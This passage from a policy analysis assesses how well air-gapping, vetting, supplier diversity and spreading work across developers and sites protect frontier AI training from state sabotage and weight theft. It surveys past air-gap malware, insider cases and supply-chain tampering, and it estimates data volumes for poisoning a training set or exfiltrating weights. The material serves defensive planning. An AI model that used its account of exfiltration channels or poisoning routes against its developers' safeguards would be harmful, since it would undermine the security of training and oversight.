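Amazon's plans would bring government computing close to the frontier. In November 2025 the company said it would invest up to $50 billion in nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for American government customers, with construction due to begin in 2026. That is more power than any single AI data centre draws today. However, Amazon will divide the capacity among Top Secret, Secret and less sensitive regions, and the less sensitive ones are connected to the internet.

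### What developers have isolated

There is no well-documented public case of a company training a leading frontier model entirely behind an air gap. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing Level 2 or moving into Level 3, with a few perhaps starting on Level 4. She said some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops. These were her informal impressions, and companies have had more than a year to improve since. The Institute for Security and Technology says current best practice falls short of Level 5, and thinks developers will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

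The companies have isolated some parts of their work. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights, as the SL5 draft would later require. It said these protections were not meant to stop the most sophisticated attackers. According to the *Financial Times*, by July 2025 OpenAI was keeping some of its technology on offline computers and blocking unapproved internet connections. Blocking only unapproved connections is a form of filtering, which is well short of an air gap.

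Security staff from both companies have contributed to the SL5 draft, although the Task Force notes that this does not mean they endorse all of it. Their involvement suggests that the companies take isolation seriously as an option, but neither has committed to building an isolated network.

Chinese developers publish much less about their security. Press reports in 2025 said that DeepSeek had restricted foreign travel by some employees, which protects secrets but does not isolate computers. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so their owners have little reason to spend heavily on preventing theft after release, but they still have reason to protect training from sabotage. A Chinese company that trains on rented accelerators in Malaysia would struggle to do so, because it controls neither the building nor the staff.

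### What isolation would cost

The construction cost looks affordable for a national programme. At a deliberately high guess of $10,000 per square metre, shielding, guarded entrances and alarms would add between $70 million and $550 million at the frontier sites that Clancy and Naugle examined, each of which cost at least $6 billion.

Amazon's government plan also suggests that isolation would not multiply the cost of a site. The plan works out at about $38 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $32 billion for Alibaba's site at Zhangbei. The two projects differ in country, chips and purpose, so the gap between them does not show how much isolation costs.

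Idle equipment could cost more than the building work. A $24 billion site that wears out or becomes obsolete in five years loses about $13 million in value every day. If security procedures left it idle a tenth of the time, the owner would waste nearly $500 million a year.

Staffing may be the hardest problem to solve. Thiergart says that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry; a Top Secret clearance commonly took around eight months in 2025. She also says that a very high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. She thinks that strict compartments, in which people know only what their own task requires, would make research prohibitively slow, and that few frontier engineers would agree to move to a remote desert site.

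The SL5 draft proposes five levels of private vetting in place of government clearances, and secure offices in cities. Only staff at the highest level could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they could not be there alone. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting will be enough, because a company can't see government intelligence files. A state-run programme could see them, but it might have to exclude some of the best researchers. This would be a smaller problem for China, since most of its AI researchers are Chinese citizens.

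Nobody has published a reliable measurement of how much isolation would slow frontier research. The formula for expected setback gives an idea of how much delay a programme could tolerate. If a rival had a 50% chance of delaying a two-year programme by six months, the expected setback would be three months. Isolation that made all work 10% slower would delay the programme by about 2.7 months, so it would be barely worthwhile. If it made work 20% slower, the delay would be six months, the same as from successful sabotage.

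A programme with a long lead could accept the slower pace more easily than one that was only a few months ahead. It could also wait and isolate only the last and most sensitive stage, if it had built the site in advance. The calculation assumes that isolation would prevent all sabotage. If isolation prevented only half of the expected setback, the programme would benefit only if isolation slowed its work by less than about 6%.

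## How well does such isolation hold against a hostile state?

Spies have been getting malicious software onto isolated networks for about 20 years. A saboteur could use many of the same routes, so these intrusions give some idea of how well an air gap would protect a training run.

### Malware on isolated networks

The security company ESET (2021) counted 17 sets of malicious tools made for attacking air-gapped networks, four of which came to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 were for spying, and at least one, Stuxnet, was also for sabotage. ESET knew of three of them only from leaked documents.

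All of the tools relied on USB drives. In most cases, the attackers first infected a computer with an internet connection and waited for someone to plug in a drive. The drive then carried the malicious code into the isolated network and stolen files back out. In a few cases the attackers used no connected computer, and ESET concludes that someone on site was helping them. About half of the tools could only send information out, so the attackers had to decide in advance what those tools would do.

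One of the 17, Agent.BTZ, got into the American military's classified networks in 2008 after someone plugged an infected USB drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. The Pentagon banned USB drives and took about 14 months to clear the infection. No public account shows what the intruders took. Some experts blame Turla, a Russian group, but ESET notes that others are not convinced.

More recent cases look similar. Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe* describes how GoldenJackal attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019, very likely to steal secrets. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) reports that the same group attacked a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. By then it had new tools that gave each infected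 computer its own job, such as collecting files, passing on commands or sending files out.

North Korean hackers have done much the same. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign, discovered in December 2025, that used removable drives to carry commands and data between isolated machines. The hackers used an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article about the Palestinian–Israeli conflict as bait, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks*, so they were probably targeting Arabic speakers. Their tools collected documents and watched for new drives.

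A more doubtful case is a USB worm from August 2025, which Mühr and Chung analyse in *Mustang PandaことHive0154、更新されたToneshellバックドアと斬新なSnakeDisk USBワームを投下*. The worm runs only on computers with a Thai internet address. They suggest that a group aligned with China may have been trying to reach isolated government systems, but an isolated computer would have no public internet address for the worm to check, so this is weak evidence of an attack on an air gap.

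None of these cases involved an AI training site. All 17 tools in ESET's survey attacked Windows. Training clusters generally run Linux, so an attacker would need different software, which some states evidently have.

In June 2026 the security company Sygnia described Operation Highland, an intrusion into Linux servers that had lasted close to a decade. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a China-linked group, Velvet Ant, had been inside a network with no direct internet access since about 2016. The group replaced parts of the login software with altered versions that recorded passwords and the commands people typed. Changing passwords didn't help, because the altered software recorded the new ones too. Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu* cites a median stay of 122 days for espionage intruders, compared with nearly 30 times that for Velvet Ant.

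The network was not air-gapped by NIST's definition, though Centrum.cz calls it that, because the intruders sent their commands through a public web server that had a path to the machines inside. A site with no such path would have blocked this particular attack.

Isolation also made the intruders harder to remove. According to SecurityBrief UK, the defenders could not download clean software from inside the network, and they had to match each replacement to several versions of Linux. They rehearsed the repair in a laboratory because a mistake could have locked the administrators out. An isolated training site would therefore need its own store of clean software, with records that let staff check whether anyone has altered the installed copies.

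There is no report that Velvet Ant damaged anything. But intruders who control the login software can usually change files as well as read them, so the group could probably have done harm.

In 2026, several supposedly closed test environments at AI companies turned out to have a route to the internet, according to reports from Anthropic in July and OpenAI in August. Engineers often misconfigure isolation, so owners have to test it regularly.

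The record certainly omits some intrusions. Security companies learn of new malware largely from data that their products send back, and isolated computers send none. ESET found that several of the 17 tools had been in use for many years before anyone exposed them. Failed attempts also leave little trace, so the record shows that states can cross air gaps but not how often they fail.

### Stealing weights and spoiling a run

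Researchers keep finding ways to get data out of isolated computers without a removable drive, for example by varying the sound or heat a machine gives off. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a method that uses changes in the power to USB ports. It works only on a computer the attacker has already infected. ESET found no confirmed attack that used a hidden physical channel like this, and advises defenders to deal with USB drives first.

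Harris and Harris (2025) take these channels more seriously in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI. They think it plausible that some states can extract a model's weights through signals leaking from the hardware, but have redacted most of their reasons. They say they watched hackers work out the structure of a small model from the electricity its hardware used. That is impressive, but a model's structure contains far less information than its weights.

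The amount of information matters because hidden channels are often slow. The table uses an illustrative speed of 100 bits a second.

| What crosses the gap | Direction | Size | Time at 100 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | Out | 2 terabytes | about 5,000 years |
| The same weights, compressed to a quarter | Out | 0.5 terabytes | about 1,300 years |
| A page of notes | Out | 3 kilobytes | 4 minutes |
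| An encryption key | Out | 32 bytes | 3 seconds |
| The main fast16 program | In | 315 kilobytes | 7 hours |
| 250 poisoned documents | In | 1.7 megabytes | 37 hours |

A thief who wanted the weights within a year would need a channel about 5,000 times as fast. A saboteur could bring in something as small as fast16, which SentinelOne found to be a 315-kilobyte program with the sabotage component inside it. The saboteur also would not need a slow hidden channel, because a training site regularly imports data, software and parts. 250 poisoned documents would make up about one part in 70 million of a 120-terabyte delivery of training data.

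Sabotage can also work without sending anything back out once the harmful change is inside. An air gap therefore protects weights from theft better than it protects a training run from sabotage.

Isolation also has limits in protecting secrets. Two terabytes of weights would take thousands of years to leak at 100 bits a second, but they fit on a memory card smaller than a postage stamp. The air gap therefore protects the weights only if guards also stop people from carrying them out. A short secret is even harder to contain. Researchers told Harris and Harris that one expert could explain to another in ten minutes an idea that makes training ten times as efficient.

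A harmful change may be small, but designing it takes a lot of knowledge. Fast16 used 101 rules to find and alter the calculations it targeted. When SentinelOne ran those rules against a large collection of software from the period, fewer than ten files matched two or more of them. Fast16's developers must have known exactly which programs their target used. A state attacking an AI developer this way would first have to get similar knowledge out of the isolated site. Good secrecy therefore makes precise sabotage harder, although it does little against cruder damage.

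### People with access

An air gap does not stop someone who is allowed inside. Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers, former intelligence officers and special forces operators. They conclude that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI developer. A senior researcher at one developer told them that well over half of the researchers at such companies were born abroad and that many are Chinese citizens. Former officials described how the Chinese state pressures people through their relatives, starting with medical care or jobs and sometimes ending with imprisonment.

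Readers cannot check most of this, because the interviewees are anonymous and the report is heavily redacted. Intelligence officers have seen cases that the public has not, but they also spend their careers looking at the worst ones. Even if their account of the pressure is accurate, it does not show how many researchers give in to it.

The evidence that insiders steal is firmer. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Insiders have stolen much more from isolated government networks. Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network in 2010, and Edward Snowden took a large collection from the National Security Agency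 before he fled in 2013.

Evidence of insiders sabotaging AI training is scarcer. In 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern for deliberately interfering with model training in a research project, and later sued him for eight million yuan (about $1.1 million). The company said its commercial models were unaffected and denied online claims that he had disrupted more than 8,000 accelerators. He had no known connection with a foreign state. The case shows that a junior employee with ordinary access can disrupt training, and a state that recruited a senior engineer could presumably do more.

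A developer could exclude all foreign citizens, but it would lose many of its best researchers and still be exposed to leaks by people like Manning and Snowden, who were both Americans with security clearances. Suspicion based on origin also falls on innocent people. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese espionage, in 2022 after several cases against scientists collapsed and critics accused it of bias. Harris and Harris want the government to vet and admit foreign researchers. They also recommend a new clearance process, partly because the current one can miss even a criminal record from another county.

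Reducing the number of people with access may help as much as better vetting. If one person in 1,000 would help a hostile state, the chance that a staff of 1,000 includes at least one such person is about 63%. For a staff of 100, it is about 10%. An isolated site would struggle to operate with so few people, because it needs technicians and guards as well as researchers, but it could restrict the most sensitive controls to a small group.

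### Equipment and buildings

A rival state can also tamper with equipment before it reaches the site. Harris and Harris worry particularly about the small processors that let administrators restart a server remotely. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes about 70% of them. Harris and Harris expect that China has already targeted ASPEED but offer no public evidence that anyone has tampered with its chips. They also say that most American substations contain Chinese components that could serve as back doors for sabotage, and they cite a television network's report that such devices have already turned up in Chinese-made transformers. The American government took one Chinese transformer to a national laboratory for examination in 2019 but did not publish its findings.

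Other cases are much better documented. Papers that Snowden leaked describe American intelligence officers intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installing surveillance devices and sending it on. In September 2024 thousands of pagers belonging to members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah exploded because Israel had arranged for them to be made with explosives inside. A state that controls the factory can evidently get past a careful buyer, since Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put some of the pagers through airport security scanners and found nothing suspicious.

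Tampering during construction also has a clear precedent. The Soviet Union hid listening devices in the concrete sections it made for a new American embassy in Moscow. The United States halted the work in 1985, and the building did not open until 2000, after American workers had replaced the top floors. The devices were for spying, but the case shows how long it can take to make a compromised building usable. A developer that found similar tampering in a half-built data centre might have to start again elsewhere.

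Some claims of tampering lack public proof. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server boards used by Apple and Amazon. Both companies denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the allegation, and the regulator published no proof. These accusations show that governments and companies on both sides fear tampering, but not how often it happens.

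A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence was to control every step from mining raw materials to installing finished parts. No country could do that for a frontier data centre within a few years. The United States depends on Taiwan for most of its advanced accelerators. China has tried to replace American designs but still relies on foreign equipment to make chips. A national programme can investigate its suppliers far more thoroughly than a company can, but it will have to trust some of them.

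Isolation gives little protection against a physical attack on a site. In late 2024 Harris and Harris toured an AI data centre with former special forces operators, one of whom thought he could destroy a vital component for less than $20,000. The site's head of security guessed that recovery would take six months to a year. Harris and Harris withhold the method but say that cheap additions to the site would block its simplest version. These are expert guesses about one building, but they suggest that a developer could spend heavily on an air gap and still leave physical equipment that is easier to attack than the isolated network.

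### How good are the defences?

Strict control of removable drives is the best-supported defence. ESET found USB drives in every attack it studied, so a site that kept unapproved drives out would have blocked the usual route. Keeping software up to date also helps, because several attacks relied on flaws that Microsoft later fixed. Ordinary precautions can deter even a state. Fast16 would not normally install itself where it found common security products, presumably because its developers wanted to avoid discovery.

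Inspecting approved drives is less reliable. Someone uploaded fast16 to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus programs, almost ten years before SentinelOne recognised what it was. In 2026 only one of those programs flagged it, and with limited confidence. Inspectors may find known malware but miss a new tool or a carefully poisoned document.

How inspectors respond to a discovery matters as much as how often they detect tampering. Suppose they catch nine tampered items out of ten. If they shut down every similar route after the first discovery, the attacker has only a 10% chance of success. If they discard each item as ordinary malware and carry on, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one through.

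Armed forces have used two-person rules for decades to stop anyone from handling nuclear weapons alone. After Snowden's theft, the National Security Agency said it would apply a similar rule to administrators who copied sensitive data. The rule makes a lone saboteur's work harder if the second person understands what the first is doing. A guard watching an engineer edit training code would probably miss a subtle fault. People also become careless. In 2007 American airmen mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country because several had skipped required checks.

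Buying from several suppliers makes it less likely that one compromised factory can affect everything. It works best if the developer also compares results from different equipment. But independence is harder to achieve than it looks. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. Those were honest mistakes, and a saboteur would still have to corrupt each supplier's product. But two suppliers may share a component or a piece of free software, and tampering with it could affect both.

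Tamper-evident seals are meant to show whether anyone has opened a container or a machine. In the 1990s a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested 94 kinds, many of them in use for important purposes, and found quick and cheap ways to defeat every one. Newer seals may be better, but a developer should not rely on them without similar tests. A seal applied after manufacture also cannot reveal tampering in the factory.

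More ambitious defences are still mostly proposals. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations about what would do most to protect AI. The ten measures ranked most important include confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to shield data and code while in use, and tamper-resistant modules for storing weights. Companies already sell forms of confidential computing, but the modules still need designing. Both are better suited to preventing theft than to stopping a poisoned document or a faulty program that staff have approved.

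The same group thought that standards for testing AI security against the most capable friendly attackers were among the most cost-effective measures. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells this kind of testing, and they disclose the conflict of interest. The idea is still sound. Air gaps, two-person rules and inspections have each been used for decades, but nobody has published a test of all of them together at an isolated AI training site against a team with a state's skills and several years to prepare.

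## Does spreading the work over many companies and sites protect it?

If a saboteur gets past one developer's defences, the country's other developers can carry on. How much this helps depends on how far behind they are and how much equipment and software they share with the victim. A developer can also spread one training run over several sites so that the run survives the loss of a building, but this is hard to combine with isolation.

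### How many developers are close to the frontier?

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so dividing the gap between a developer's score and the best score by 14 gives a rough estimate of how many years behind the developer is. The table shows this estimate for each developer's best model released by mid-August 2026.

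| Developer | Country | Best score | Behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | United States | 161.7 | 3 weeks |
| Moonshot | China | 157.3 | 4.4 months |
| Google | United States | 157.1 | 4.6 months |
| Alibaba | China | 156.4 | 5.2 months |
| xAI | United States | 156.2 | 5.4 months |
| DeepSeek | China | 155.2 | 6.3 months |
| Meta | United States | 155.2 | 6.3 months |
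| Z.ai | China | 152.0 | 9 months |

Comparing release dates gives much the same result for the best Chinese model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 19 weeks after the first American model with a higher score. That gap is small by past standards, since Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. Kimi K3 was also close behind in July on another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 57 points to the leader's 61, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

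The leading American companies are so close that their order changes quickly and depends on the test used. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated OpenAI and Anthropic level. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) then put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 60. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design and AI research.

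### Falling back to the runner-up

If a saboteur disables the leading company, the country falls back to the runner-up. The national setback is roughly the time the runner-up needs to reach the point where the leader was:

national setback = (leader's score − runner-up's score) ÷ yearly rise in the best score

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. At 14 points a year, that two-point gap is about seven weeks of progress. The scores are rounded, so the true gap could be from one to three points, or four to 11 weeks. Even 11 weeks is well short of the six months that Delaney treats as significant.

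The median stay in first place is also about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which counts 17 changes of lead after February 2024. The match is partly a coincidence, because a company's new model often replaces its own earlier one. OpenAI held first place for six months, from December 2025 to June 2026, with four successive models.

The size of the setback therefore depends heavily on when the saboteur strikes. In April 2026 OpenAI's newest model was 5.8 points ahead of anyone else's, so the formula gives a setback of five months. In practice, Anthropic passed that score only 47 days later with a model it must already have been developing. In July 2023 the best model from any other company was nearly seven points behind GPT-4, and scores were rising by only about six points a year. Losing OpenAI then would have set the United States back about 13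 months. GPT-4 kept its lead for roughly a year, and Epoch AI finds no model has led for as long since. Having several strong developers gives much more protection now than three years ago, but another breakthrough could leave one company far ahead again.

The formula rests on several other assumptions:

- **Released models show who is ahead.** OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until the following March. A saboteur might disable a company whose best model is still secret and well ahead of anything on the market.
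- **The index measures the right skills.** Lee's figures put Claude Fable 5.1 three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on software engineering. If programming matters most for automating AI research, losing OpenAI might cost the United States very little, and losing Anthropic would cost more.
- **The runner-up keeps its normal pace.** It might speed up by hiring the victim's staff and renting its idle accelerators, or slow down while it searches its own systems for intruders.
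- **The leader is not pulling away.** This could fail in exactly the case that worries supporters of MAIM. If AI researchers doubled the leader's pace for six months, a two-point gap would grow to nine points, and the runner-up would need nearly eight months to make it up.

### Disabling several companies at once

A saboteur could try to disable the runner-up as well. The next table applies the formula to the August scores and measures each country's setback against its own best model.

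| Companies disabled | Best American developer left | Setback | Best Chinese developer left | Setback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | OpenAI | 3 weeks | Alibaba | 3 weeks |
| Top two | Google | 4.6 months | DeepSeek | 1.8 months |
| Top three | xAI | 5.4 months | Z.ai | 4.6 months |
| Top four | Meta | 6.3 months | MiniMax | 8.2 months |

In either country, a saboteur would have had to disable four companies to cause a six-month setback. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all four would succeed only about 6% of the time. The companies would also be on guard once the first attack was discovered, so the attacks would have to happen at nearly the same time.

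China would have needed to disable only two American companies to draw level. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the best American score would have been Google's 157.1 points, just below Moonshot's 157.3. Google has since released much stronger models, so the same attack would probably achieve less now. The United States could also fall back on a published open-weight model, which would be about four months behind according to Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026). But that would not replace the teams needed to build the next model.

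### What do the companies share?

A saboteur might not have to attack four companies separately, because they buy from the same few suppliers and run much of the same software.

| Shared resource | Concentration | When the companies would feel its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading American accelerators | Over months, as deliveries stop |
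| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies make almost all of it; SK Hynix had about 62% of the market in mid-2025 | Over months |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 63% of the world market in 2025 | At once |
| Electricity | Three main grids cover the mainland United States | At once, unless a site has its own generators |
| Operating system | All 500 of the world's fastest listed supercomputers run Linux | After a bad update |
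| Training software | 63% of organisations in a 2024 Linux Foundation survey used PyTorch | After a bad update |

The memory figure comes from Counterpoint Research and the cloud figure from Synergy Research, two firms that follow the technology industry. Neither figure counts frontier training separately, so the table gives only a rough idea of how exposed the leading developers are.

The chip factories are the hardest to replace, but losing them would do the least harm at first, because developers would keep the accelerators they already have. An American attack on TSMC would also cripple American companies. A Chinese attack would hurt China less, since China makes some of its own accelerators, but it depends heavily on a single manufacturer, SMIC, to produce them.

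Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) uses Taiwan as a warning about where to put data centres. It says data centres are unlikely ever to become as concentrated as chipmaking, but warns that countries hosting American sites could use them as leverage in a dispute. A company that spreads its work abroad may therefore be less vulnerable to a single fire or missile but more dependent on foreign governments.

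Cloud companies are a more immediate weakness. Both OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A serious attack on Amazon could disrupt the two leading developers at once, although neither depends on Amazon alone. Google, Meta and xAI mostly run their own data centres, so the attack would be less likely to affect them.

A fault on a shared power grid can also affect several sites at once. Project Rainier in Indiana and Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio are both in the area served by the grid operator PJM. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to their own generators almost at once. The generators kept them running, which suggests that a short blackout would do little harm to a well-equipped site, though a long one could exhaust its fuel.

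The easiest way for a saboteur to reach many developers is through software they share. In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package to a public download site under the name of a component that PyTorch needed. For five days, people who installed the test version of PyTorch also got the malicious package. A more patient attacker spent over two years winning the trust of the volunteers behind XZ Utils, a compression program used in most versions of Linux, and added a back door in 2024. A Microsoft engineer found it after noticing that logins took half a second longer than usual. If he hadn't found it, almost every developer could have been exposed.

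Differences between the companies' chips and software limit this danger. Google trains on its own accelerators with its own software, JAX, so an error planted in PyTorch or in Nvidia's software would probably not affect its main training runs. A country with five developers is better protected if they use different chips and software, although it is cheaper for them all to buy the same.

### Training one model at several sites

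A single company can also depend less on one building by splitting a training run between sites. If four equal sites share a 90-day run and one burns down on day 60, the other three can finish the remaining 30 days of work in 40 days. This delays the run by about ten days, compared with a year if the company had only one site and could not train elsewhere.

Spreading training over several sites is difficult because they have to keep their copies of the model in agreement. In ordinary training, all the accelerators combine their updates after every step. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each update takes two bytes per weight, and a step lasts ten seconds. Each site would have to send two terabytes every ten seconds, or 1.6 terabits a second. A large company can send this much data over its own optical fibres. Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several data centres,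 and OpenAI has said it did the same with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Microsoft has gone further by linking new AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 1,000 kilometres apart.

Developers can also let the sites communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site starts from the same weights and trains its own copy for several hundred steps. The sites then average the changes to their weights and start again from the combined result. With 500 steps between exchanges, the trillion-weight model would need only about 3.2 gigabits a second.

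DiLoCo worked almost as well as ordinary training on models with up to 400 million weights. Later projects have been larger:

- **INTELLECT-1** (2024) had 10 billion weights and trained on up to 112 accelerators across three continents. They spent 83% of the time on computation, and 96% when all of them were in the United States. It scored only 100 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's best ordinary chat model that month scored 129.
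- **Covenant-72B** (2026) had 72 billion weights and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the public internet.
- **Decoupled DiLoCo** (2026), from Google DeepMind, trained a model with 12 billion weights in four American regions over links of two to five gigabits a second. The other sites could continue when one failed.

These projects are still far from the frontier. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations to train, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight for every token. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, is about 1,000 times as many. The frontier companies have shown that they can train across several sites connected by very fast private links. Nobody has publicly shown that slow links are good enough for a model of that size.

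Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out. Most of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, and many sites can do that separately and send back the results. But each of those sites needs a recent copy of the weights, so a thief has more places to steal them from.

### Can a dispersed run also be isolated?

Several companies can each isolate their own training, at several times the cost. Isolating one run that spans several sites is much harder. The SL5 draft's limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave would also slow updates to other sites. At 63 kilobytes per second, one full two-terabyte update would take a year. Even compressed a hundredfold, it would still take almost four days.

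The draft's alternative is to send encrypted drives by courier. If the courier travels once a day and each training step takes ten seconds, the sites will train for 8,640 steps between exchanges, many more than developers have tested in these projects.

| Method | Steps between exchanges | Time at ten seconds a step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 10 seconds |
| Covenant-72B | 30 | 5 minutes |
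| INTELLECT-1 | 100 | 17 minutes |
| DiLoCo, main experiment | 500 | 83 minutes |
| DiLoCo, longest interval tested | 2,000 | 5.6 hours |
| Daily courier | 8,640 | 24 hours |

In the DiLoCo experiments, the model's perplexity was about 3% higher with 1,000 steps between exchanges than with 50, and even a small deterioration can matter a great deal at the frontier. The copies drift further apart the longer they train separately, so a daily exchange would probably do more harm. But the number of steps between exchanges may be a poor guide to a much larger run, since a 90-day run with a daily courier would still have 90 exchanges, and DiLoCo's main experiment had only 128. Measuring the harm from daily exchanges would require a test on a large model.

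If the courier's trip and the checks at both ends take six hours and the accelerators sit idle, the sites lose a fifth of their working time. They could keep training during the journey, but the updates would be out of date by the time they were combined. Two sites an hour apart could exchange updates several times a day, but a single attack or regional blackout would be more likely to affect both.

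Every exchange of updates between sites gives a saboteur another chance to tamper with the model. An update is a list of up to a trillion numbers, and an inspector cannot detect tampering by reading it. Engineers can reject an update that looks very different from the others and test the combined model, but an attacker who controlled one site might keep the changes small enough to pass both checks. The damaged weights would then spread to all the other sites, although dispersal would still protect the run from a fire at any one of them.

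A developer therefore has to decide which danger matters more. If it fears missiles, it should use distant sites with fast connections. A developer more worried about spies should keep the weights in one well-guarded building and store encrypted checkpoints elsewhere. The checkpoints preserve the work already done, but the training run still stops if the building is lost.

### One national project or many companies?

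A government could merge its leading developers into a single project with military guards, vetted staff and its own isolated site. The project would be harder to enter than an ordinary company, but the country would have no other leading developer to fall back on.

Suppose a rival has a 20% chance of getting into a national project and a 50% chance of getting into each of five companies. If the attempts are independent, it gets into at least one company 97% of the time but into all five only 3% of the time. The national project is therefore much better at keeping secrets, since a thief needs to get into only one company, but the separate companies are much safer from a saboteur who wants to stop the whole country's work and so has to get into all five. Shared suppliers weaken the companies' advantage against sabotage. If the saboteur has a 10% chance of corrupting software that all five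 use, the chance of disabling all of them is at least 10%, however well each one guards its own buildings.

The expected setback is also smaller with separate companies. A 50% chance of losing the leader for seven weeks sets the country back three and a half weeks on average. If a successful attack on a national project caused a year's delay, a 20% chance of success would mean an average setback of ten weeks. To match the separate companies, the project would have to reduce the attacker's chance to about 7%. It could also limit the damage by keeping a second site ready, which would cost billions of dollars but might shorten the setback to a few weeks.

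These sums leave out the main attraction of a merger. A single project could pool the companies' accelerators and researchers and perhaps build a longer lead. But Clancy and Naugle suggest a reason for caution. They propose measuring a country's AI power partly by how many frontier models it has in the newest and earlier generations, much as analysts compare air forces by generations of aircraft. By that count, a country that replaced five developers with one would lose strength, even if the new project produced a better model.

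The Manhattan Project shows that a centrally controlled programme can use several sites and methods. The US Army ran the project, which enriched uranium in three ways at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and made plutonium in reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, so a failure in one process would not have ended the effort. The project was less successful at keeping secrets, since Soviet agents such as Klaus Fuchs worked inside the guarded laboratory at Los Alamos.

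A government could borrow from both approaches by keeping several companies in competition and paying for guards, inspections and spare electrical equipment at each. It could also require them not to depend on the same software and suppliers. This would preserve the runner-up, but every company would need enough vetted engineers and security specialists, who are already scarce.

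## Once a model exists, how cheaply can it be copied or rebuilt?

Sabotage that wrecks a developer's accelerators may leave its finished model intact, because the weights are a file that the developer can copy in minutes. People who call a model cheap to "replicate" can mean five things. Someone who has the weights can run them or adapt them with further training. It is also possible, without the weights, to distil the model by training another on its outputs, or to train an equivalent from scratch with known methods. The fifth and most demanding meaning is running enough copies to speed up AI research.

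The table gives rough costs for a model with about a trillion weights, except for the cheapest distillation, which produces a much smaller model. Most of the figures assume that an accelerator rents for $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek uses in its own accounts.

| Meaning of "replicate" | What it takes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run copied weights | The file and one server with eight accelerators | $16 an hour |
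| Adapt them | Hours to weeks on hundreds or thousands of accelerators | $10,000 to $4 million |
| Distil from outputs | Billions of tokens of answers and another model to train | $10,000 to $2.5 million |
| Retrain with known methods | Thousands of accelerators for two or three months | $6 million to $13 million for the final run, and far more with the research |
| Run enough copies to speed up research | Several megawatts of accelerators or more | About $32 million per megawatt |

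### Running a copy

Anyone can download Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral AI. The company published the weights on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) says that the model has 1.05 trillion weights but uses only 52 billion at a time. It is a "mixture of experts" with 128 specialised sub-networks, of which four work at each step alongside one that is always active. The computer has to keep all the weights in memory because any expert could be needed next, but it does far less calculation than if it used every weight.

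Developers often compress a finished model by storing each weight with fewer bits. At four bits, or half a byte, the sum is:

memory = 1.05 trillion weights × 0.5 bytes = 525 gigabytes

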